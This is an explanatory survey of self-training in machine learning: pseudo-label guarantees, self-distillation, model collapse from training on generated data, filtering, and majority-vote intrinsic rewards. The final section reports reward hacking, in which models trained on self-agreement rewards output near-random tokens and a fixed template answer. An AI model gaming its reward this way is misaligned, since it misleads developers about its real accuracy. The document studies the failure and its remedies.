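
Unlike self-distillation, pseudo-labelling also uses unlabelled inputs, which can reveal that a label is out of place among similar examples. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2021) proved a guarantee based on this idea in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. They call two images neighbours if slight alterations, such as cropping, can make them nearly identical. The student learns to match the pseudo-labels and to give the same answer for an image and its altered copies.

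The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Expansion: take any small group of images from one class, add all their neighbours in that class, and the group becomes at least $c$ times as large, with $c$ greater than 3, or fills the whole class.
- Separation: slight alterations rarely turn an image of one class into an image of another. The share of images for which this can happen is $\mu$.
- Reasonable pseudo-labels: fewer than a third of the images in each class have a wrong one.

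The student's error rate is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}_{\text{pseudo}}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\text{Err}_{\text{pseudo}}$ is the error rate of the pseudo-labels. If 10% of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, $c$ is 5 and $\mu$ is zero, the student gets at most 5% wrong. In the formula, $c$ may not exceed one divided by the largest share of wrong labels in any class, so poor pseudo-labels weaken the guarantee even when the images expand well.

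A student model can correct a few scattered mistakes in its pseudo-labels by learning from the correct labels of similar images. Suppose an image of a fox has the pseudo-label "dog", but many similar images are correctly labelled "fox". To fit the wrong label, the student must either treat near-identical images differently or also call the others dogs, which contradicts their labels. Calling the first image a fox contradicts only one label. This correction also depends on the assumption that slight alterations to an image don't change the animal's species.

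Clustered mistakes remove this pressure. Suppose all the white foxes in snow have the pseudo-label "dog", and few other foxes look like them. Their neighbours are then mostly each other, so adding the neighbours hardly enlarges the group, and expansion fails. A student can call them all dogs without contradicting a label or treating similar images differently. More unlabelled photographs of white foxes would only enlarge the cluster, because the model would mislabel them too.

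The other assumptions can also fail. In tests by Gilhuber and colleagues, FixMatch accepted so many wrong labels for ambiguous digits that at least one class exceeded the limit of a third. A slight alteration is also more likely to move an ambiguous image from one class into another. The simplest form of the theorem also assumes unlimited unlabelled data and a training process that finds the best possible student. A developer without true labels can't verify the error rate of the pseudo-labels or the separation between classes, so the theorem is more useful for explaining success than for predicting it.

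### Language models that improve on their own text

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether traits grow over rounds of self-training, cites two recent cases in which language models improved after training on their own outputs. In the more surprising case, *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the researchers had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and then trained it on those solutions. They didn't run the programs or check whether they were correct, and they removed only empty answers and single-line stubs.

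Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, improved the most. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with tests, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The share it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, so its answers had not all become alike. The other five models in the study also improved on single attempts, by 2.1 to 7.5 percentage points.

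Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation based on how language models choose tokens, the short pieces of text they produce one at a time. At some points in a program, which they call locks, only one token is right, such as the name of a variable defined earlier. At other points, called forks, several tokens are reasonable, such as when the program could begin with either a loop or a recursive function. At a lock, a model may give the right token the highest probability but still leave some probability on many wrong ones. These small risks add up over a whole program. If a program has 100 locks and the model has a 1% chance of error at each, it gets through all of them 37% of the time. Reducing the chance of error to 0.1% raises that to 90%.

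A setting called temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its choices. At temperature $T$, each probability $p$ becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$. A low temperature makes errors less likely at locks but reduces variety at forks, while a high one does the reverse. No single temperature suits both, and changing it only moved the original Qwen model's score between 41.3% and 43.5%.

Training can affect locks and forks differently. Zhang and colleagues sampled the solutions at an altered temperature and discarded unlikely tokens at each step. At a lock, few tokens besides the correct one remain, so training concentrates probability on it. At a fork, several good options remain, and training makes their probabilities more even. The researchers measured the trained model's probabilities and found less weight on unlikely tokens and more variety among the likely ones.

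This resembles removing weak components in regression. The model already ranked the right tokens highly, and training removed some of the noise that kept it from producing them. By the same reasoning, if the model ranks a wrong token highest at a lock, training on its own text would make that mistake more likely.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2 without discarding unlikely tokens. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and others turned into gibberish halfway through. Training on this material still raised the score from 42.4% to 48.1%, provided that the trained model discarded unlikely tokens when it answered. Correct programs therefore can't have been the main source of the gain. The 48.1% is the best result from several combinations of training length and temperature, though nearby combinations scored almost as well. The researchers used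 the benchmark's tests to compare these combinations, so outside information helped identify the best version but played no part in the training.

Roe and colleagues also cite Hu, Diao and colleagues (2026), who take the opposite view of bad samples. Their paper, *Refining Large Language Models with Self-Generated Data Through Iterative Training*, warns that a model can easily get worse if it trains on its own data without careful filtering. They trained models to criticise their own data as well as produce it, so the filter's errors come from the same model as the data. They report that Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models improved both at following instructions and at judging quality.

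A filter can also draw on outside information. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a model trains only on its own programs that pass a strict test of whether they run. Its gains accumulated over successive rounds, and it beat a model trained on supplied examples on all 25 held-out tasks. The benefit grew roughly in proportion to the share of accepted programs that were correct, which ranged from 25% to 100%. Cleaning up token probabilities may therefore explain a useful one-off gain, while continued improvement depends more on the quality of the filter.

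Some mathematical guarantees of improvement concern a model's confidence rather than its correctness. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a form of sharpening in which a model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. A round counts as a failure on a question if the model ends up giving its own most probable answer a probability of one half or less, so a model that gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 would count as a success. Under the paper's assumptions, the effect of low initial confidence fades exponentially over the rounds.

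### When correct answers make a model worse

Self-distillation can also remove something the model needs. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a popular variant in which the teacher is a copy of the model with a correct solution in its prompt. The student answers without the solution in its prompt and learns to imitate the teacher.

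On 100 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model working unaided averaged about 13,000 tokens per answer, was right 30% of the time, and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" 182 times per answer. With the full solution in view, it was right 98% of the time in about 1,900 tokens, with fewer than nine such words. Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct answers of each kind and tested it on four sets of competition problems:

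| Test | Before training | Trained on unaided answers | Trained on answers written with the solution in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Every training answer was correct, so wrong labels can't explain the drop. Kim and colleagues argue that the model learned a confident style that works only when the solution is already known, and that it then expressed doubt and checked its steps less often. The two sets of answers also differed greatly in length, so it is hard to isolate the cause from this comparison alone. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment using ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and a penalty for using any of ten words that express uncertainty. Performance fell in that experiment too, but by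 less.

The same variant of self-distillation had worked well in chemistry, where the questions were of only six main types and the test questions resembled the training ones. Kim and colleagues varied the number of mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, the method quickly reached high training scores and shortened the answers by as much as eightfold, but with 512 it fell behind ordinary reinforcement learning. Hesitation seems to be useful on new problems but unnecessary on familiar ones, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

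Kim and colleagues got their best results with a teacher that stayed fixed at the original model. When they instead moved the teacher 5% of the way towards the student at each update, answers shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which the student learns to sound more certain, its parameters are blended into the teacher, and the teacher then supplies even more confident targets.

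## When does training on generated data make a generative model collapse?

Self-distillation keeps its original inputs and changes only the targets. When a generative model trains on its own samples, the inputs change too. Anything missing from the samples is also missing from the next model's training data, and any mistake in the samples becomes something to learn. Over many rounds this can lead to model collapse. (A policy that trains on its own rewards can also lose diversity, but there the cause is the reward rather than the sampling.)

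The subject became famous in July 2024, when *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). The paper studies sequences of models, called generations, and defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the training set of the next. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare cases, the "tails" of the data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

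The paper names three sources of error that compound over the generations:

- Statistical approximation error comes from training on a finite number of samples, which may leave out something rare. This is the main source, and it would vanish with unlimited samples.
- Functional expressivity error arises when the model cannot represent the data exactly. A single bell curve can't represent data with two peaks, for example, however many samples there are.
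- Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, such as a bias in the optimisation method or the choice of loss. It can remain even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent them.

### How rare cases disappear

Suppose 1% of the photographs in a dataset show white foxes, and each generation trains on 100 photographs sampled from the previous model. Assume every model reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly, so that sampling is the only source of error. The chance that 100 photographs include no white fox is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If that happens, the next model gives white foxes a probability of zero, and they cannot reappear in later generations.

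If the sample happens to contain two white foxes, their share rises to 2% and the next generation starts from there. The share drifts at random until it reaches zero or 100%, where it stays. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a process always ends with a single surviving outcome, and that each outcome's chance of surviving equals its original share. White foxes therefore have a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

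Something similar happens to data that vary continuously. Suppose the data are numbers that follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with variance $\sigma^2$. Each generation draws $n$ numbers from the previous curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean $\bar{x}$:

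$$\hat{\sigma}^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{\sigma}^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

The variance estimated from $n$ samples tends to be slightly too small because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. If each generation is fitted to $n$ samples from the previous one, the expected variance after $t$ generations is $(1-1/n)^t$ times the original. With $n = 100$, about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500. With $n = 10{,}000$, 99% is left after 100 generations.

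These are averages over many possible runs, and a few runs with a large variance pull them up. A typical run loses more variance. With $n = 100$, the median variance after 100 generations is only about 13% of the original.

The theorem in the *Nature* paper uses a variance estimate that divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$. This correction keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance still converges to zero with probability 1 because each generation multiplies it by a random factor. If the variance falls by half in one generation and rises by half in the next, the average factor is 1, but only 75% of the variance is left. With $n = 100$, the median after 100 generations is about 36% of the original variance.

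*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that averages over runs are a poor guide to collapse because developers of large language models can usually afford to train only one sequence of models. The paper therefore defines collapse by the probability that a single long run ends up at least a fixed distance from the truth.

### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues ran their language model experiments on OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on real text, the Wikipedia collection wikitext2, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely tokens.

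The researchers then gave the model 64-token blocks of text and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset, had it write another, and repeated this for nine generations, with five runs in each setting. Perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they included a random 10% of the original data in every generation's training set.

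Over the generations, a larger share of the generated text was text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, which fits the loss of rare cases. Later generations also began to produce passages that the original model would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalizing repetition did not help and roughly doubled perplexity compared with the original experiment.

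In this experiment, both finite sampling and beam search tended to remove rare text. Beam search, which the models used to generate text, keeps several candidate continuations and favours the most probable ones, so it filters out unusual wording. A later experiment, described below, suggests that the choice of generation method matters a great deal.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the Gaussian example and in the worst setting for OPT-125M, each generation's data replaced all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when generated data accumulate alongside the original data instead.

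They ran experiments with several kinds of generative model, then used linear regression to explain the results. In linear regression, the target is a weighted sum of $d$ inputs plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each generation contributes $n$ examples, with the targets supplied by the previous generation's model plus fresh noise. The expected error of generation $t$ on real data, above the unavoidable noise, is

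$$\text{replacing: }\ \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\times t\qquad\qquad \text{accumulating: }\ \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

The sum in the second formula never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

The result can be checked by tracking the errors. Let $e_1$ be the error that noise causes in the first model, and let $e_2$ and $e_3$ be the further errors from noise in the second and third batches. Under replacement, the second model's error is $e_1+e_2$ and the third's is $e_1+e_2+e_3$. Since the noise in each batch is independent and equally large, the expected squared error grows by the same amount with each model. Under accumulation, the second model averages over two batches, one with error $e_1$ and the other with error $e_1+e_2$, so its own error is $e_1+e_2/2$. The third model averages over all three batches, and its error is $e_1+e_2/2+e_3/3$. Its expected squared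 error is therefore $1+1/4+1/9$ times that of the first model.

The advantage doesn't come only from having more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a version in which each generation trains only on samples from the latest model, but on as many as the accumulated dataset would contain. If the first model's error is 1, the errors are:

| Generation | Replacing | Replacing with a growing dataset | Accumulating |
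|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Accumulation limits the error but never removes it, because $e_1$ stays at full size in every later model. The proof also makes the simplifying assumptions that the real data follow a linear rule, every generation reuses the same inputs, and every batch has the same size. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Barzilai and Shamir for the point that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. The 2026 paper also examines a different failure, in which generated labels cause an automatic selection step to discard inputs that matter before the final model is fitted.

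In the experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained sequences of small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. These were the losses on held-out stories:

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
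| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

The improvement under accumulation may partly reflect longer training, since a larger dataset means more updates. But size doesn't explain the whole difference, because GPT-2's loss still rose to 2.18 when it trained on a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate. Sampling temperature had a larger effect. At a temperature of 0.3, which favours likely tokens, replacement raised the loss to 5.82 by the fourth generation and 9.85 by the tenth, compared with 2.39 and 2.91 at a temperature of 1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment measured drift from model-written text rather than from human writing.

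The researchers used 40,000 examples to train a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data in each generation, the loss rose sharply in the first synthetic generation and then changed little. When synthetic data was added to the earlier data instead, the loss stayed roughly constant for eight generations.

The results for images were less reassuring. A sequence of variational autoencoders (networks that compress images and learn to generate new ones) trained on photographs of faces eventually produced a single kind of face when each model's outputs replaced the earlier training data. Adding the outputs to the earlier data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. With accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major ways, but details such as glasses and accessories largely disappeared, even though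 the models could still reconstruct glasses in real photographs.

### What counts as collapse

Whether the face generator collapsed depends on the definition. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Under three of them, a model collapses if its error on real data rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Under another four, it collapses if the variance of its outputs shrinks to zero, their main clusters vanish or blur together, rare cases disappear, or the model begins to generate things outside the real data's distribution. The last defines collapse as a change in the scaling law, the rule for how error falls as the amount of data grows.

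Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result counts as collapse. In one earlier experiment with generated faces, with accumulation, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues said accumulation had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

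Schaeffer and colleagues found similar shifts in what collapse means within the work of Shumailov and colleagues. In the Gaussian theorem, the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit because each generation estimates the mean slightly wrongly, and these errors add up like the steps of a random walk. The shrinking variance does not cause this growth. With 100 samples per generation, the expected squared drift after 100 generations equals the original variance. In the language-model experiment, by contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that perplexity rose at first and then settled. The result counts as collapse because the models began to produce text that did not belong to the original distribution.

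Schaeffer and colleagues also object that replacement is unrealistic. Existing internet data remains available after developers train a model, and developers have been using more data over time. Llama's training data, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first model to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. The researchers expect accumulation to prevent a catastrophic rise in error, but they still expect models to lose some rare cases. They can't say how many or how quickly. Schaeffer and his co-author Sanmi Koyejo also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so the two papers are not independent assessments.

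They also calculated how long collapse would take in the simple model where sampling is the only error. The expected number of generations before only one outcome is left grows in proportion to the number of samples times the entropy, a measure of how varied the original data are. By this estimate, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of successive models before noticing total collapse. But a case expected to appear once in the entire training set has a 37% chance of vanishing in a single generation, however large the set is. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) addresses this more immediate loss of rare cases.

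*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still lacks a general definition of model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it broadly, as performance getting worse as more generated data go into training.

### The cost of a fixed synthetic share

Even if error stops growing over the generations, synthetic data can make additional training data less useful. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. In a simple version of their linear model, the error is approximately

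$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples, $p$ is the synthetic share, and $c^2$ measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. Adding examples shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $c^2 = 1$ and a synthetic share of 10%, the error can't fall below 0.01, however large the dataset.

The paper is best known for stating that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse in this sense, but its formula shows that the effect may be small. At 1%, the floor is 0.0001, which equals the first term only when there are 10,000 examples per input dimension. The floor would matter most to developers with very large datasets, and less as the generated data improve, because $c^2$ then falls.

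This doesn't contradict the result for accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that error need not keep growing over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues showed that it may stop falling as the dataset grows. Dohmatob and colleagues' measurements partly support their theory. When they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on mixtures of model-written stories, moderate shares of newly generated stories slowed the improvement from more data. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the synthetic stories were of good quality and the error did not clearly stop falling in the experiment.

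Training on generated data may harm larger models more. When trained on purely synthetic stories, deeper versions of GPT-2 did better than shallower ones if the training set was below about 10 billion tokens, but worse if it exceeded 30 billion.

Experiments closer to commercial practice have had mixed results. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied one round of large-scale training. Mixing natural text with synthetic rephrasings of existing text caused no deterioration at foreseeable scales. Adding textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch often caused deterioration, even when natural text made up a large proportion of the mixture. A rephrased document keeps much of the information in its source, which may explain the difference.

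Recent theory has focused on how to combine the two kinds of data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same kind of floor when a model trains on a mixture by stochastic gradient descent, which makes small updates from a few examples at a time. Training in two stages avoids the floor, so the order of the data can matter as well as the proportions. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

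Adding fresh real data in every round may not fully prevent a model's output from drifting away from the real data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses image generators that work by gradually removing noise and are trained with a fixed share of new real data in each round. The error from cutting off an idealised mathematical process at a finite point is enough by itself to cause drift.

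A model can remain stable even when it trains only on synthetic data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model collapses if its data trace back, directly or through other models, to a learner with no stable source of information. A model that learns only from a well-supported neighbour need not collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) had earlier proved that a simple statistical language model always collapses when it trains solely on synthetic data. The two results are consistent because the training loop in the earlier proof has no stable source.

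### Three rounds with larger language models

Most experiments that found collapse trained small models on unselected text and measured perplexity, while most that found improvement trained stronger models on carefully designed data and measured task performance. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these factors in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* by training capable models on simple, unselected text and measuring both perplexity and task performance.

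They used OLMo-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The original training text for these models is public, so the researchers could measure perplexity on it. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens and then continued training on them. The model wrote either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of text sampled from the original corpus. The researchers averaged the scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. After three rounds, the results were:

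| Model | Prompt | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Before self-training | 59.9 | 11.04 |
| 7B | None | 58.6 | 11.84 |
| 7B | 3 tokens | 58.4 | 11.99 |
| 7B | 64 tokens | 59.0 | 12.01 |
| 13B | Before self-training | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| 13B | None | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| 13B | 3 tokens | 63.1 | 10.07 |
| 13B | 64 tokens | 63.6 | 10.12 |

Naive self-training lowered the average benchmark score in every round in all six settings, although a few individual benchmarks rose by up to half a point. Perplexity also rose in every round, except that the 13B model without a prompt improved from 9.61 to 9.32 in the first round, then got worse.

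Filtering by the model's own perplexity didn't help either. For one round, the 7B model generated three times as much text as needed, and the researchers kept the third with the lowest perplexity, the middle third or the third with the highest. The average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, so the best result only matched the original model. All three versions had slightly worse perplexity than the one trained on unfiltered text.

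To check that the training settings were not the cause, Nakamura and colleagues trained the same starting models on a billion tokens of real text from the corpus that OLMo-2's developers had used for its second stage of training. Perplexity fell for both models. The 7B model's average score rose to 60.6, while the 13B model's stayed at 65.3, compared with 64.5 after one round of training on its own text. The evidence against the synthetic text is therefore clearer for the 7B model, which improved on both measures when trained on real text.

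Falling text quality seems more likely than lost diversity to be the main cause of the collapse. A measure of how much the generated texts differed from one another showed no consistent relationship with task performance. But when GPT-4o compared unprompted text from the 7B model with text from the original corpus, it rated the model's text better 10.8% of the time in the first round and 1.4% in the third.

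Whether this is model collapse again depends on the definition. The scores fell by one or two points, and three rounds are too few to show whether the decline would continue. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-improvement succeeds, the gains probably come from human-designed pipelines that bring in outside intelligence. They tested only training without such a pipeline. In the coding experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model improved by training on programs that nobody had checked. That method used prompts for a specific task and deliberately altered the sampling, whereas Nakamura and colleagues had their models continue writing general text.

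### Filtering generated data

A filter can help only if it recognises good samples better than the model's own confidence does. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model's confidence identifies good answers. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, a task with a single correct answer. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates for each problem, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of problems, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%.

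Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the first model's answers. Without a filter, the new model was less accurate than the first, even with 10 million examples, 50 times the original number. When a perfect filter removed every answer outside the 1% tolerance, accuracy nearly doubled.

An imperfect filter can also work. Suppose a share $p$ of the generated answers is wrong, and the filter keeps a correct answer with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones after filtering if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, or equivalently

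$$p<\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

In an idealised two-class problem with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that a model trained on filtered generated answers gets everything right if the share of wrong answers before filtering is below a threshold, and everything wrong if it is above. The threshold is 80% for a filter that keeps every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the filter accepts wrong answers as readily as correct ones, the threshold is 50%, the same as with no filter. This happens when a model filters its own answers by confidence but is equally confident in its mistakes and its correct answers.

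In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They compared several ways of choosing generated summaries for training, and the best was to pick those that shared the most words with the human summaries. Training on an eighth of the generated summaries, chosen this way, gave better results than training on the entire human-written set.

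Selecting summaries with Llama 3 worked little better than selecting them at random, even though Llama 3 writes better summaries than Llama 2. Training on the summaries that Llama 2 itself selected produced a better model than the one that wrote them. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 tended to select examples that were easy for it to learn from. Llama 2 also had access to many articles that were not in its original training set, so the success of self-selection did not come from the model's outputs alone.

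Over many rounds, the filter's mistakes matter more. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a verifier that accepts only samples close enough to its own predictions. In their linear model, repeated filtering moves the trained model towards the verifier's assumptions, whether or not these are correct.

A simplified example shows how early progress can reverse. Suppose the true value is 0, the model starts at 3, the verifier's belief is centred on −1, and each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier. The model moves from 3 to 1, then to 0, −0.5 and −0.75. Its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A stricter verifier speeds up this process but doesn't change where it ends. The model settles at the true value only if the verifier has no bias.

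Yi and colleagues found the early gains and the plateau in an image generator that they trained on only 500 handwritten digits and then retrained for 40 rounds on its own images. In each round, a verifier selected the 10% of images of each digit that looked most real. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. The best filtered model reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality got much worse.

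They also trained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds. With a filter that compared the summaries with human-written ones, performance improved and then levelled off. Without the filter, it fluctuated around its starting level, with no clear decline.

In the experiment with digits, the strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator. Its selections therefore carried information from real images the generator had never trained on. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and the generator stopped improving early or got worse with the weakest ones.

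## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

An intrinsic reward depends only on the policy's own answers or probabilities, with no outside verifier. Researchers have mostly tried it on mathematics, where a program can easily compare final answers. In principle, a policy could train this way on any problem, including unsolved ones.

### Votes and confidence scores

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version. Each training step has four parts:

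1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem in a small batch.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
4. A single reinforcement learning update makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

How much training raises or lowers a solution's probability depends on its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If 20 of 32 solutions end in the answer "12", the average reward is 0.625. Those 20 solutions have an advantage of 0.375, and the other 12 have −0.625. If all 32 agree, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the update, even if the shared answer is wrong.

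The majority answer is a pseudo-label that the policy chooses anew at every step. It can be useful because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single answer. This difference in accuracy is a form of generation-verification gap, the amount by which a model is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. If single answers are right 40% of the time and majority answers are right 55% of the time, the gap is 15 points, and training towards the majority answers should raise the accuracy of single answers. But training also closes the gap, because once all the answers to each problem agree, a vote is no more accurate than a single answer.

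Other intrinsic rewards measure confidence instead of agreement. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares majority voting with four of them. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against the truth.)

- Probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a solution.
- Trajectory-level entropy, despite its name, averages the logarithms of those probabilities.
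- Token-level entropy gives a higher reward when the policy concentrates its probability on few tokens at each step.
- Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities for the next token are from an even spread.

### Early gains and a template answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with 16 problems per step and 32 solutions per problem. For comparison, they ran the same training with rewards based on the true answers. They tested the models on American mathematics competition problems that were not in the training sets.

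At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. It matched training on true answers when the problems came from MATH, a collection of 12,000 problems, or from a set of 919 older competition problems. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,400 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply, while accuracy with true answers kept rising. On MATH, accuracy also collapsed if training continued for more than two passes through the data.

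As accuracy collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The model had begun to hack the reward by writing nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to every problem.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a run in which the template answer was "1". Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general model, ended up giving that answer to almost every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. The paper proposes excluding the final answer's tokens from the update, so that the reward acts only on the reasoning before them. With this change, accuracy stayed close to the level reached by training on true answers.

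Shafayat and colleagues also tried stopping training early, which worked well because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test. Finding that step requires some true answers, so they held out 1% of DAPO. Training on only the easiest third of the problems greatly delayed the collapse. This worked even when they identified easy problems by how strongly the original model's answers agreed with one another, which requires no true answers.

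The remaining remedy took majority answers from the original model once and kept them fixed, which made training more stable and was about as effective. Training on fixed labels can still fail, however. In an extreme test, He and colleagues generated answers to 1,024 problems once, then updated the model 1,024 times using those answers and their majority votes. The model came to agree with the votes completely, and its accuracy on the test competitions fell to zero.

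### How a small lead becomes near-certainty

He and colleagues derive the feedback loop from the KL-penalised objective, whose exact solution multiplies an answer's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. Under majority voting, $r$ is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for all others. If the most common answer has probability $p$, one fully optimised round raises it to

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

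In other words, the odds $p/(1-p)$ grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

Suppose $\beta = 1$, a wrong answer has probability 0.40 and the right one has 0.35. The odds of the wrong answer are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 2.72 gives 1.81, which corresponds to a probability of 0.64. The other answers share the remaining 0.36 in their old proportions, so the right answer falls to 0.21. Repeating the calculation gives:

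| Fully optimised rounds | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If the right answer had started at 0.40, the same calculation would have raised it to 0.93.

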